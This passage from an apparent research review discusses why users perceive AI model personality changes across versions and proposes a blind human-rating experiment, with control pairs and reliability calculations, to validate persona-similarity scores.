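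At least three things could cause these impressions. The provider may have changed the system prompt or the version behind the name without announcing it. The context may have changed, because a new chat lacks the earlier conversation and a long one may no longer fit in the model's input. Or the user may have heard about other people's updates and mistaken ordinary variation between answers, such as a curt reply, for a sign of one.

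The work on coding sessions shows that context alone can have a large effect, even when the model version stays the same. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the drift gap was 0.04 after one step and 0.68 after 25 steps. When Ding and colleagues inserted a short reminder that the model was an AI assistant without preferences, along with an example of a brief answer, most models' ratings returned almost to the top of the scale.

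A user or researcher can narrow down why a model seems to have changed by saving several conversations and replaying them every month through the API, with the exact version name, system prompt and history fixed. If the new replies differ from the old ones by no more than the within-version distance, the version probably hasn't changed, and the impression more likely comes from the context, the app or the user's expectations. If they differ by more, the provider has probably changed something without changing the version name.

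### A blind test of the scores

None of these studies compares persona scores with blind human ratings of whether two versions have the same character. The closest evidence is the ratings of text similarity collected by Qiu and colleagues and the trait labels collected by Findeis and colleagues, and both concern single answers. A direct test could work as follows:

1. Choose about 40 pairs of an older and a newer version, from several model families. Add 20 control pairs in which both sides are separate samples from one version.
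2. Hold ten conversations with each side, using the same system prompt, no stored memories and the same five user messages. Write the messages so that they make sense after any reasonable reply. One conversation could start with the failed driving test and continue with "I don't think I can face another lesson."
3. Remove model names, mentions of updates and anything else that gives away the version.
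4. Show each rater both sets of conversations in random order, without revealing how many pairs are controls. Ask how likely it is that one character wrote both sets, on a scale from 1 to 5. Ask what differs, and which set the rater prefers, only afterwards.
5. Recruit regular users of the older version and people who have never used it.
6. Compute every score on the same conversations.

Raters need to see several conversations, each with several turns, because some changes appear only later in a chat and some habits are noticeable only when repeated. Asking about preference last keeps people from calling a version different just because they dislike it.

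The control pairs, in which the version has not changed, show how often raters see a difference without an update. Suppose raters place 55% of the real pairs and 30% of the control pairs on the "different" side of the scale. The 25-point gap is the evidence that people notice real updates. If the gap is 40 points for regular users and only 10 for newcomers, it takes experience with a model to recognise its character, and a score validated only on newcomers would be the wrong guide to how an update will feel to regular users.

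As with the ratings of text similarity, agreement among raters limits how strongly a score can correlate with the average rating. For ten raters the formula for this ceiling becomes √(10r ÷ (1 + 9r)), so an average correlation of 0.3 between two raters gives a ceiling of about 0.90. A score that correlates with the average rating at 0.6 would reach two thirds of that ceiling. The researcher should calculate the ceiling separately for regular users and newcomers, because one group may agree much more than the other.

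The correlation should leave out the control pairs. If they are included, a score that distinguishes changed versions from unchanged ones could produce a high correlation even if it can't distinguish a small update from a large one. The number of version pairs matters more than the number of conversations. With 12 pairs, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.87. With 40 pairs, the interval is about 0.36 to 0.77, and somewhat wider if the same version appears in several pairs.

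To measure the effect of expectation, the researcher could tell half of the raters that one set of conversations comes from "an updated version", including for some control pairs where this is false, and explain the deception afterwards. If these raters see a difference in 45% of the control pairs and the others see one in 30%, the label accounts for 15 percentage points. Chae and colleagues similarly used false labels to test judges.

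Reading transcripts is different from using a model every day. An experiment could give volunteers an assistant for two weeks and secretly switch half of them to the new version after the first week. At the end, all the volunteers would say whether the assistant's character had changed. They would have to agree in advance to a possible switch, and the reactions that Do and colleagues recorded are a reason not to recruit people who depend on an AI companion.
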